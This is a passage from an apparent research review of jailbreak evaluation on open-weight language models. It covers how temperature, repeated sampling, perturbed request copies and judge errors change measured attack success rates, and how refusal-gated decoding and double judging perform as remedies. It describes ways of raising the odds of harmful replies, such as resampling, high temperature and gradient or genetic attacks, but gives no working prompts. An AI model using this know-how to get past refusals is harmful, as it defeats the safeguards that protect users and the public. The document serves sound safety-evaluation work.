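Biroli calls α an entropic barrier, by analogy with a passage that is hard to get through because it is narrow rather than high. For example, suppose there are eight possible refusal openings and one compliant one, and each refusal opening scores 4 units higher. The odds against compliance are then 8 × e^(4/T) to 1. Raising the temperature shrinks the exponential factor, but refusal keeps an advantage because there are still eight ways to refuse, which add ln 8, or about 2.1, to the barrier.

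For Qwen2.5 7B, the average α is 2.14. The table applies this value to a copy with a 1% chance of success at T = 1.

| Temperature | Biroli's formula | Whole barrier divided by T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.085% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 10% |

The constant part makes p less sensitive to temperature in both directions. It also limits p to e^(−α), or 11.8% here, which p approaches as the temperature rises. In practice, incoherent output would lower the success rate long before p got close to that limit. The formula leaves out incoherence, so it cannot describe a success rate that rises and then falls.

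Biroli tested the formula on Qwen2.5 3B, whose average α is 1.81, using 100 AdvBench requests at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Each request had 100 perturbed copies, with 300 replies per copy. He estimated α from the data at T = 1 and used it to predict the results at the other four temperatures. The prediction errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than when he divided the whole barrier by T. When he fitted the model separately at each temperature, the average α stayed flat and the other part of the barrier fell in proportion to 1/T, as the formula requires.

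This is good evidence for a constant part in one small model between T = 0.5 and T = 1.5, but the cause of that part is less certain. Granite Guardian labelled the replies, and only 14% of a hand-checked sample of its positive labels on this model were correct. If the judge wrongly flags a similar share of replies at every temperature, the errors add a constant to the success rate and make it look less sensitive to temperature. The estimate of α also depends on the judge, and its average at T = 1 rises from 1.81 with Granite Guardian's labels to 4.70 with the HarmBench classifier's labels on the same replies.

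The fitted values also imply that models differ in sensitivity to temperature. The average α is 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.68 for Gemma 2 9B. For a copy with p = 1% at T = 1, raising T from 0.5 to 1.5 would increase p from 0.016% to 4.0% on Llama, but only from 0.15% to 1.9% on Gemma. Biroli's temperature test did not include either model.

Temperature should matter less when every attempt uses a new perturbed copy. What counts then is the average of p over copies, and the easiest copies, which have η near zero and hardly respond to temperature, contribute most to it. Biroli assumes that η follows an exponential distribution with rate β, which gives

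average p = e^(−α) · βT / (1 + βT)

With typical fitted values for Qwen2.5 3B (α = 1.81 and β = 0.41), the average is 2.8% at T = 0.5, 4.7% at T = 1 and 6.2% at T = 1.5. In a smaller experiment with four selected copies of each of 30 requests, Biroli measured 3.1%, 5.6% and 9.8% at the same temperatures. The measured rise is steeper, but still only about threefold when the temperature triples.

### How temperature and the sample budget interact

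Raising the temperature can lower the success rate for one attempt and raise it for many. For example, in a test set with two requests, the model might refuse the first and answer the second under greedy decoding. At T = 1, it might answer the first with probability p = 0.02 and the second with p = 0.9. If both requests follow the two-token formula and the outputs stay coherent, their p values are 0.0004 and 0.988 at T = 0.5, and 0.125 and 0.75 at T = 2.

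| Decoding | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| T = 0.5 | 49% | 50% | 52% |
| T = 1 | 46% | 59% | 93% |
| T = 2 | 44% | 87% | practically 100% |

With one attempt, greedy decoding gives the highest success rate and T = 2 the lowest. Sampling occasionally turns the second request's harmful answer into a refusal, and this loss outweighs the small gain on the first request. With ten attempts, the order reverses, because the second request almost always succeeds at least once and the first has ten chances to produce a harmful answer. Testing with one reply per request could therefore show no effect of temperature, or even make higher temperatures look safer, on a model that becomes much easier to jailbreak with repeated sampling.

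For a single hard request, raising the temperature has the same effect as allowing more attempts, because the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on Np, the number of attempts times the chance that each one succeeds. In the example with α = 2.14, a 50% chance of at least one success requires about 815 attempts at T = 0.5, 69 at T = 1 and 20 at T = 2.

Raising the temperature increases p by a larger factor for harder requests, so no single multiplier applies across a whole test set. This should also make the failure curve steeper. Suppose the share of requests with p below a small threshold ε is proportional to ε^b at T = 1, so that the failure curve is a power law with exponent b. If temperature divides the whole barrier, a request's p is below ε at temperature T only if it was below ε^T at T = 1. The share of such requests is proportional to ε^(bT), so the exponent becomes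 bT. With b = 0.3, a tenfold increase in attempts halves the remaining failures at T = 1 but removes three-quarters of them at T = 2. If α were the same for all requests, the exponent would still be bT, because α would only multiply the threshold by a constant. Biroli's fitted values of α vary between requests, and temperature does not reduce the spread in p that this causes, so the curve probably steepens less in practice.

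## What temperature experiments on open-weight models have found

Howard and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that changing decoding settings such as temperature can substantially raise the rate of harmful replies, but later experiments disagree about the effect of temperature. Average compliance was lowest at T = 1 in one experiment, the attack success rate peaked near T = 1 in another, and refusals kept weakening up to T = 2 in a third. Differences in how many replies each experiment sampled and what it counted explain much of the disagreement.

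### Average compliance and changes of label

Larsen tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 unchanged requests. Each model answered each request five times, with different random seeds, at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. There was no truncation. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five replies did not all receive the same label.

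| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average jailbreak success rate rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1, with about half of the rise between T = 0 and T = 0.3. Above T = 0.3, Qwen 3's rate hardly changed, while Llama's kept climbing.

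Across the 20 replies to each request, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of requests. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance, so they were not necessarily jailbreaks. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the figure fell to 11.4%. The most unstable requests were mainly about copyright, where a model may have no clear rule to follow.

Average compliance, by contrast, was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen's other results imply an average of about 6% across all four temperatures, and so about 7% across the three lower ones. Larsen suggests that replies at T = 1 may have been less coherent. Severe incoherence seems unlikely, because Beyer and colleagues also sampled without truncation and found that the success rate after many replies was highest near that temperature. Another possibility is that random sampling turned some of the model's usual harmful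 answers into refusals or partial answers, as in the two-request example in the previous section.

The number of requests with at least one compliant reply is more informative about repeated attempts. Larsen got at least one compliant reply for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model (13%), about twice the average compliance rate. For these combinations, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliant reply was only two. That median leaves out the hard requests, because a request with a 0.001 probability of compliance per attempt would usually produce no compliant reply in 20 attempts.

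Larsen also checked how often a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority of the five replies at that temperature. Agreement was 98.7% at T = 0, 95.1% at T = 0.3, 92.8% at T = 0.7 and 90.3% at T = 1. The single reply was one of the five that determined the majority, which raises the agreement. Majority labels are useful for judging a model's typical behaviour, but they can hide rare failures. If a model refuses four times and complies once, the majority label is a refusal, and a single refusal agrees with it even though the model also gave a harmful reply.

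### Ten replies to prompts the model usually refuses

Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures on seven models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. They used 1,300 prompts that the models should refuse and 1,350 that they should answer. For each model, they selected the prompts it refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten replies to each at T = 1, 1.5 and 2. Three judge models classified each reply as a refusal or not by majority vote.

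At T = 2, 84% to 98% of single replies were still refusals, depending on the model and prompt set. The table's second column combines the three prompt sets, weighted by size. The other columns give the share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten replies.

| Model | Still refused in one reply, T = 2 | Non-refusal in ten, T = 1 | Non-refusal in ten, T = 1.5 | Non-refusal in ten, T = 2 |
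|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 85% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 94% | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 87% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 96% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The second and last columns describe the same replies. Qwen2.5 7B still refused in 91% of single replies, but a quarter of its prompts got at least one non-refusal in ten replies. If every prompt had the same 9% chance of a non-refusal on each reply, about 61% of prompts would have had at least one. The measured share was much lower, so the non-refusals must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts.

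These figures are not jailbreak success rates. Between 8% and 17% of the prompts in the table, depending on the model, are harmless ones that the model wrongly refused under greedy decoding, so answering them at a higher temperature corrects a mistake. Even when the prompt is harmful, a reply that doesn't refuse may be evasive or too vague to help anyone.

Average refusal rates again do not show much of the change. On XSTest, which tests for both unnecessary and missed refusals, Gemma 4 E2B refused 83.5% of the harmful prompts under greedy decoding and 85.1% at T = 2, so sampling must have added refusals on some prompts that the model had answered without it. Yet across the three sets, a fifth of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding got at least one non-refusal in ten replies at the higher temperature. An evaluator who looked only at the XSTest average would miss this and conclude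 that the higher temperature made the model slightly safer.

Truncation may explain why Llama's rate was so low at T = 1 and almost tripled between T = 1.5 and T = 2. Howard and colleagues used p-less sampling for Llama and the standard top-p and top-k settings for the other models. The adaptive cut-off in p-less sampling can exclude every compliant opening at T = 1 and readmit some at higher temperatures, as top-p does in the two-token example. The rates for different models therefore reflect their sampling settings as well as their safety training.

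### A peak near T = 1

Beyer and colleagues measured the effect of temperature with many more samples, drawing 1,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B to each unchanged request. ASR@1,000 was highest near T = 1 and dropped sharply at higher temperatures as replies became incoherent. At low temperatures, replies were more repetitive and more often followed a fixed refusal pattern.

The 200-token example in the previous section shows why 1,000 attempts could not make up for incoherence. At T = 1.5, each token has about a 7.5% chance of being nonsensical, so a whole reply avoids nonsense only about once in six million attempts. More attempts can compensate for a modest loss of coherence, but coherence falls so quickly as temperature rises that the peak probably cannot move very far.

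This result is compatible with the low average compliance Larsen found at T = 1. A higher temperature can lower average compliance over single replies while raising ASR@1,000, as the two-request example showed on a smaller scale.

It is also compatible with the results at T = 2, because Howard and colleagues chose truncation settings that kept most replies coherent. Their initial test of Llama with top-p alone produced the same collapse that Beyer and colleagues saw. The peak success rate near T = 1 therefore comes from one model under untruncated sampling, and truncation could shift it to a different temperature.

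### Altered requests and stronger attacks

Temperature matters less when the request itself varies. When Hughes and colleagues repeated their experiment on perturbed copies of each request at T = 0 instead of T = 1, success rates fell, but often only slightly. Among the text models, the drop ranged from 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, with both extremes on closed models.

At T = 0, a model nearly always gives the same reply to a given altered copy of a prompt, so that copy's chance of success is close to either 0 or 1. A new copy can still succeed where the last one failed. If one copy in 100 gets a harmful reply at this temperature, 100 random copies have a 63% chance of including at least one that does, even though the model adds no randomness. When the wording was not altered, Hughes and colleagues found almost no benefit from drawing 500 replies at T = 0 on any text model except Gemini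 Pro.

Their open-weight success rates of 94% for Llama 3.1 8B and 52% for the model with circuit breakers were measured at T = 1. The variety of the copies probably contributed more to these rates than the temperature did. Biroli's smaller experiment on Qwen2.5 3B supports this, since tripling the temperature only about tripled the average chance of success. That is equivalent to allowing three times as many copies, a small change for an attacker who can already try 10,000.

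When the attack uses a fixed prompt, the effect of temperature depends on the attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on Llama 2 7B at several temperatures. They used system prompts describing different personalities to change the model's operational state, which is the condition that earlier instructions put it in. They used 50 AdvBench requests and counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the highest possible score.

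One attack optimises its text using the model's token probabilities. Without a system prompt, its success rate rose from 2% at T = 0 to 20% at T = 1, or from one successful request to ten. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both rates are imprecise. The attack's developers reported their results at T = 1, and Park and colleagues suggest that the attack partly relies on random sampling.

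The other attacks showed different patterns:

- **Rewriting by a second model.** Success rates stayed between 0% and 18%, with no clear temperature trend in the differences between system prompts.
- **Genetic search.** The system prompts gave similar success rates at T = 0, and the differences between them grew as the temperature rose. With the attack based on token probabilities, the differences shrank.

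For that last attack, the system prompt had a larger effect than temperature. At T = 0, telling the model to be conscientious raised the success rate from 2% to 58%, even though the instruction had nothing to do with safety. When they used no attack, Park and colleagues found no successes at T = 0 on any of their seven models with any system prompt. They generated only one greedy reply per request, so this result does not rule out the rare failures that appear in larger samples.

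### Keeping the greedy refusal

Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, a way to use high temperatures without losing refusals. The software starts a greedy reply and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. If the reply no longer matches any opening, the software discards it and samples a new one at the chosen temperature. If the reply continues to match an opening, the user receives the complete greedy refusal.

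A greedy reply that starts with "I" could still become "I cannot", so the software keeps checking. If the next word is "think" and no refusal opening on the list starts with "I think", the software switches to ordinary sampling. The check usually takes only a few extra tokens, because refusals tend to begin in similar ways.

At T = 2, the method raised the average share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten replies fell from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%. For prompts the model did not refuse, the median response time rose by 2.2–4.3%, and at least 98.1% of these prompts still received high-temperature replies. Some prompt classifiers preserved a similar share of refusals, but on one prompt set they triggered greedy decoding for up to 77% of the prompts the model would have answered, which removes the variety that a high temperature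 is meant to provide.

Most of the remaining failures begin with a refusal whose wording is not on the list. For Qwen2.5 7B, the software failed to recognise 20.3% of greedy refusals at T = 2 and sampled new replies to those prompts. About a fifth of the new replies were not refusals, which explains nearly all of the model's overall loss of 4.3%. The software missed only 2.5% of Llama's refusals, but 40% of the new replies were not refusals. A better list would therefore help Qwen most, although each missed refusal matters more for Llama.

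The method can only preserve decisions the model already makes under greedy decoding, so it offers no protection when the greedy reply is harmful, and it preserves mistaken refusals. It lowered the share of harmless prompts answered by 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points compared with ordinary sampling at T = 2.

Perturbed copies are likely to weaken the protection further, because each copy has its own greedy reply, and Hughes and colleagues found at T = 0 that some of those replies are harmful. Howard and colleagues did not measure this risk, because they tested prompts without jailbreak attacks. A user who downloads the weights of an open-weight model can also leave out the protection, because it is part of the software that runs the model.

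### What still varies at T = 0

Greedy decoding does not always produce the same reply on real hardware. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

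Graphics processors make similar rounding errors on a much smaller scale. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order in which fast software adds numbers depends on the shape of the calculation, which changes with the number of prompts in a batch. Rounding can therefore give the same prompt slightly different token scores in different batches. If the two highest scores are nearly equal, this difference can change which token ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice.

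*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often batching changes the token a model chooses. On a set of mathematical problems, batching changed Llama 3.1 8B's choice at 0.48% of steps. Across five models and three test sets, the rate was between 0.3% and 1.3%. If changes at different steps were independent, a rate of 0.48% would give a 200-token reply about a 62% chance of at least one change. A short refusal has fewer steps at which the text can diverge.

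*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results varied several times more with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, than with FP16, which keeps more digits. It also notes that a changed token often doesn't change the outcome, for example when "that" replaces "the".

Larsen processed prompts in batches of 32 and did not turn on the settings that make calculations more reproducible. At T = 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 17.6%. Among requests whose replies differed, the label changed for only about 19% on Llama and 10% on Qwen.

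Some of those changes came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and so could label identical text differently. Its labels varied for 1 of the 643 Llama requests with five identical replies and for 9 of the 154 such Qwen requests. If the Qwen rate applied to all 876 requests, the judge alone would account for about 51 of the 81 Qwen requests whose labels changed at T = 0. This estimate is rough because it rests on nine cases, and replies that differ may be harder to label. Still, the results suggest that much of Qwen's apparent instability at T = 0 could come from the judge, whereas nearly all of Llama's came from changes in the replies.

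An evaluator can reduce hardware variation by using software that keeps the order of addition fixed. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) runs the same cases with and without such software to isolate the effect of batching on refusals. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding differences shift the token probabilities from which the software samples. These small shifts may therefore also matter above T = 0, although ordinary random sampling will usually hide them.

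### Where the disagreements come from

Four of the experiments include Llama 3.1 8B, so the differences between them cannot all come from the choice of model.

| Experiment | Replies per request | Truncation | Result on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | 5 at each temperature | None | Label changed for 5.1% of requests at T = 0 and 23.6% at T = 1 |
| Howard and colleagues | 10 at each temperature | P-less | At least one non-refusal for 3.2% of refused prompts at T = 1 and 15.6% at T = 2 |
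| Beyer and colleagues | 1,000 at each temperature | None | ASR highest near T = 1, then a sharp fall |
| Hughes and colleagues | Up to 10,000, each to a new perturbed copy | Not stated | ASR of 94% at T = 1 |

The evidence is clearest for the number of replies. Howard and colleagues found a high survival rate for single replies and a much higher chance of at least one non-refusal in ten replies, but these results differ only in how replies were counted, since the models, prompts, settings and judges were the same. The number of replies also best explains why temperature can look harmless in an average over single replies and harmful in ASR@1,000.

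Truncation accounts for much of the difference at high temperatures because it largely determines whether replies stay coherent. A claim that success falls above T = 1 is therefore incomplete without the truncation settings.

The choice of judge affects both the measured compliance rate and how stable it appears. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 8.3% of them as compliance, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6%. When Larsen kept only the replies on which the judges agreed, the share of requests whose label changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that fall may come from discarding real borderline cases rather than from removing judging errors.

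How much temperature affects the success rate depends on the strength of the attack. Park and colleagues found different temperature patterns for different attacks, even with the same model, requests and judge. An attack that makes compliance possible but unlikely can gain a lot from random sampling. Attacks that use perturbed copies of a request gain less because the copies already provide variety, and an attack that succeeds almost every time can improve only slightly.

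These factors cannot fully explain the gap between Larsen's 23.6% and Howard and colleagues' 3.2% for Llama at T = 1, because the two experiments differ in several ways. Larsen used no truncation, labeled partial compliance separately, and included many copyright requests. Howard and colleagues used p-less sampling, classified responses only as refusals or non-refusals, and started from prompts that Llama had already refused. Separating these effects would require running the same requests with and without truncation and scoring the responses both ways.

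## How judging errors grow with the number of samples

ASR@N counts a success if the judge flags any of the N replies, so drawing more replies gives the model more chances to comply and the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so it wrongly flags one safe reply in 200. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 100 replies is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. With 1,000 replies it is 99%. The table gives this model's apparent ASR for judges with different false-positive rates.

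| False-positive rate | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Keeping the apparent ASR below 1% at N = 10,000 would take a false-positive rate of about one in a million.

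Real models do give some harmful replies, and judges miss some of them. If a judge flags a share s of harmful replies and a share f of safe ones, the share of all replies that it flags, in Nguyen and colleagues' formula, is

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The apparent ASR for the request is then 1 − (1 − q)^N. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.005, a flag from the judge is much more likely to be correct on an easy request than on a hard one.

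| True p | Replies flagged | Flagged replies that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 65% |
| 0.001 | 0.59% | 15% |
| 0.0001 | 0.51% | 2% |

At large N the failure curve depends on the hard requests, where nearly every flag is wrong.

High agreement with human raters on single replies can hide how judging errors add up over many samples. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that the judge Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies. In all five disagreements, the judge flagged a reply that the raters considered safe. Its false-positive rate was therefore at least about 5%, even if all 97 replies were safe. At that rate, ten safe replies per request would give an apparent ASR of 41%. The rate may be lower on plain refusals, which are easier to recognise.

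### Recurring errors and missed successes

The table for the safe model assumes that every safe reply has the same risk of a false flag. But a model tends to refuse a given request in similar words each time, so a judge that misreads one refusal is likely to misread the next. Such errors add up more slowly, for the same reason that ASR@N rises more slowly when p varies between requests. Suppose the average false-positive rate is 0.5%, but all the errors fall on one request in 20, where the rate is 10%. The apparent ASR then reaches 5% by N = 100 and stays there, instead of reaching 39% at N = 100 and later 99%.

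Angell and colleagues' test of Olmo 3 suggests that errors cluster on certain requests, at least with the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge and a high threshold. Only 18% of requests had even one flagged reply among 10,000 samples. If the false-positive rate were the same for every request, it could be at most about 0.002%, because a higher rate would have produced flagged replies for more than 18% of requests.

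Some judging errors are independent even when the replies are identical. Across all temperatures, Larsen's main judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Not all of these differences create a false success, since the labels also distinguish refusal from partial compliance. But a judge whose verdicts are sampled can eventually label a refusal as a success, even after labelling the same text correctly many times.

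Missed successes have the opposite effect, lowering the measured success rate. If a judge detects 30% of harmful replies, a request's measured p is 0.3 times its true value, so the request needs about 3.3 times as many attempts to reach the same measured success rate. If the failure curve follows a power law with exponent 0.3, this raises the measured failure rate by a factor of 3.3^0.3, or about 1.4, and a true rate of 10% appears as 14%. When misses are random, more sampling gives the judge more chances to detect a success, so the measured failure rate still falls, but later. If the judge never detects a harmful answer to a particular request, however, that request counts as a failure at every N.

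False positives and misses do not reliably cancel. False positives matter most when p is small, while misses reduce q most, in absolute terms, when p is large. Even if the two balance at one N, they usually will not at another.

### Four verdicts on one experiment

Nguyen and colleagues' 100 replies to each of 50 unchanged requests show how judges diverge as samples accumulate.

| Judge | What counts as success | One reply | 100 replies |
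|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | No listed refusal phrase | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Risk score above 0.5 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions | Specific and convincing answer | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | One author's judgement | not done | about 42% |

The three automated judges agreed completely when each request had one reply. A small error rate could explain their disagreement at N = 100. If 4% of replies lack a listed refusal phrase, the keyword check has a 13% chance of finding no such replies when each of 50 requests gets one reply, but a 43% chance of finding at least one for every request when each gets 100. Some of the replies that passed the check were incoherent texts containing words from the request.

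StrongREJECT's instructions guard against that by counting a reply with no relevant content as a refusal. They also call for the higher score in uncertain cases, which is reasonable for catching harm in a single reply but adds false positives when the best of 100 counts. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 version of this judge. Manual review largely agreed with its verdicts on the requests it counted as successes, which is some evidence that its positives are correct but little evidence about how many successes were missed. Some may have been missed because a separate scoring model picked the best candidate among the 100 replies and could have passed over a harmful one.

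The judges' order of strictness in the table also varies by attack. For an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages, the keyword check gave a success rate of 96% and the Qwen3 judge 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English. For an attack that uses a fictional scenario, the fine-tuned classifier counted no successes in 150 cases, while the Qwen3 judge counted 56.

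### Incoherent text at high temperature

Incoherent text contains no refusal phrase, so a keyword check counts it as a successful jailbreak. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) reports that a check for refusal openings misclassified every incoherent reply in a human-labelled set, while language models answering a plain yes-or-no question about compliance misclassified none of them.

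A small share of incoherent replies is enough to distort ASR@N. Howard and colleagues found that 0.1% of Qwen2.5 7B's replies were incoherent or unclear at T = 1, 0.5% at T = 1.5 and 1.2% at T = 2. If a judge counted all of these as successes and they were spread evenly over requests, they alone would produce an ASR@100 of about 10%, 39% and 70%, respectively. ASR@100 would then appear to rise sharply with temperature even if the model never complied.

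A judge that requires a relevant answer counts the same incoherent replies as failures. Beyer and colleagues used such a judge when they found that ASR@1,000 fell sharply above T = 1. A keyword check on those replies would probably have shown success staying high or rising, so the choice of judge can reverse the apparent effect of temperature.

### What human audits have found

Biroli audited 500 of the four million replies in the large Qwen2.5 3B run, without knowing how the two judges had labelled them. A reply counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in a degraded form. The table leaves out 37 replies that Biroli marked as unsure.

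| Flagged by | Replies in the run | Harmful among those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Granite Guardian only, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Granite Guardian only, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| HarmBench classifier only | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

Granite Guardian's precision, the share of the replies it flagged that were harmful, was 14% when weighted by the size of each group, with a 95% interval of 9% to 23%. Precision was 79% for the HarmBench classifier and 88% for replies that both judges flagged. On the 20 hardest requests, Granite Guardian wrongly flagged about 1.4% of replies. That error rate would produce an apparent ASR@100 of 76% even if the model never gave a harmful reply.

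The HarmBench classifier, the stricter judge, was more precise but missed more harmful replies. Of the harmful replies that at least one judge flagged, it caught 30%, while Granite Guardian caught 85%. Both figures overstate the share caught because they leave out the harmful replies that neither judge flagged. If the rate of 3 in 96 is representative of all the unflagged replies, about 119,000 of them are harmful, four times the 29,000 or so that the judges found. This estimate rests on three replies, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 40,000 to 340,000, but even the low end exceeds the number that the judges found.

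On the central estimate, about 3.7% of all replies were harmful, close to the 4.4% that Granite Guardian flagged. Its overall rate would then be nearly right, even though six in seven of the replies it flagged were not harmful. Agreement between two overall rates is therefore poor evidence that a judge is accurate.

Beyer and colleagues had two people grade 400 replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The judge's precision was 59% for greedy replies and 54% for sampled replies that were the only one flagged for their request. The researchers chose those sampled replies because a single false positive would change the result for the request. The small difference suggests that sampling did not make individual flags much less reliable, at least for the numbers of samples they used.

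*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports lower precision for the same judge. Its human labellers graded 6,642 flagged replies from four open-weight models, some to unchanged requests and others to attacks that included up to 10,000 perturbed copies per request. They judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful, even though they counted partial compliance as harm and ignored factual errors. (The paper's text assigns its percentages to the wrong groups.) Precision depends on how often the model complies as well as on the judge, and a test with many attempts at hard requests collects more false flags, which makes the gap between 22% and 54% less surprising.

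### How far judges agree with each other

Larsen's two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same label to 89.1% of the replies that both of them judged. Most of that agreement is easy to achieve, because both judges labelled most replies as refusals. From their overall label rates, chance alone would produce 71% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the judges cover:

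κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Even 0.62 overstates how well the judges agree on compliance, the label that determines ASR. Of the 3,453 replies that at least one judge labelled as compliance, both judges gave that label to only 1,417, or 41%. Claude labelled 2,915 replies as compliance, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 940 of those as plain refusals.

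Changing only the judge model can matter even more. Davis and colleagues ran a gradient-search attack on an open-weight model and asked each of three small models whether the replies complied. They reported an ASR of 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B as judge, 10% with Ministral 3 8B and 88% with Gemma 4 12B. They ran the attack separately for each judge, so some of the 82-point range could come from differences between runs.

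### Testing the remedies

An evaluator can send every flagged reply to a second judge and count it as a jailbreak only if both judges flag it. This gives the same labels as running both judges on every reply, but the second judge reads far fewer of them. In Biroli's run, it would have read 174,000 replies instead of four million. If two judges each had a false-positive rate of 0.5% and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be 0.0025%, and the apparent ASR@1,000 of a safe model would fall from 99% to 2.5%.

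Biroli's audit implies that both judges wrongly flagged about 640 of the same replies, roughly seven times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both judges to flag a reply therefore still leaves an average of 1.6 false positives per request, which could affect most requests at N = 10,000 if the errors were spread evenly. The rule also discards about 85% of the harmful replies that at least one judge found. It left 39 requests with no success in 10,000 attempts, compared with 5 under the HarmBench classifier alone.

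How much a second judge helps depends on which two judges are paired. Re-judging Granite Guardian's positives with the HarmBench classifier raised precision from 14% to 88%, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four other judges were little better than guessing on replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. StrongREJECT had already removed the obvious refusals, so this result applies to re-judging and does not mean that judges mislabel half of all replies.

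Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous but mostly wrong on some requests. A judge's accuracy could fall to 17% on replies that all the other judges had mislabelled. Keeping only the 41 of 100 requests that the judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%, but the smaller set leaves out the harms that are difficult to judge.

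**A more conservative judge.** In a method proposed by Davis and colleagues, a language model sees only the reply and reconstructs the request it answers. The model then compares this reconstruction with five decoys, and the reply counts as a success if the reconstruction matches the original request in most comparisons. The method almost never flagged refusals, and it cut the range between judge models from 82 points to 12 on the gradient-search attack. But its average error on replies that gave substantial harmful answers was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because it could not recover the request from the reply. Judging a refusal takes one model call, and judging any other reply takes at least seven.

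Auditing a random sample of flagged replies measures precision per reply, but ASR@N depends on whether each request has at least one real success. Checking each request's flagged replies until a person confirms one is therefore more useful. In Biroli's run, 361 requests had a reply that both judges flagged, and at 88% precision an auditor would need about 410 checks to confirm most of them. The hardest requests need far more checks each. With 2 real successes in 97 flags, each confirmation takes about 50 checks.

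This approach requires the evaluator to keep sampling after the first flag, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends. If sampling stops there and the flagged reply is rejected, the request remains unresolved, as in Hughes and colleagues' experiment. Auditing only flagged replies also cannot find missed successes. If misses make up 0.1% of unflagged replies, an auditor has to read about 3,000 unflagged replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

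Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to 76% of 288 replies, while each agreed with the automated judge on 81% to 82%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by contrast, the researchers agreed with 95% of the 90 hired labellers' assignments that they reviewed. Written criteria and a second annotator make an audit more reliable but add to its cost.

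**A corrected curve.** With known error rates, an evaluator can solve the earlier formula for the true probability:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

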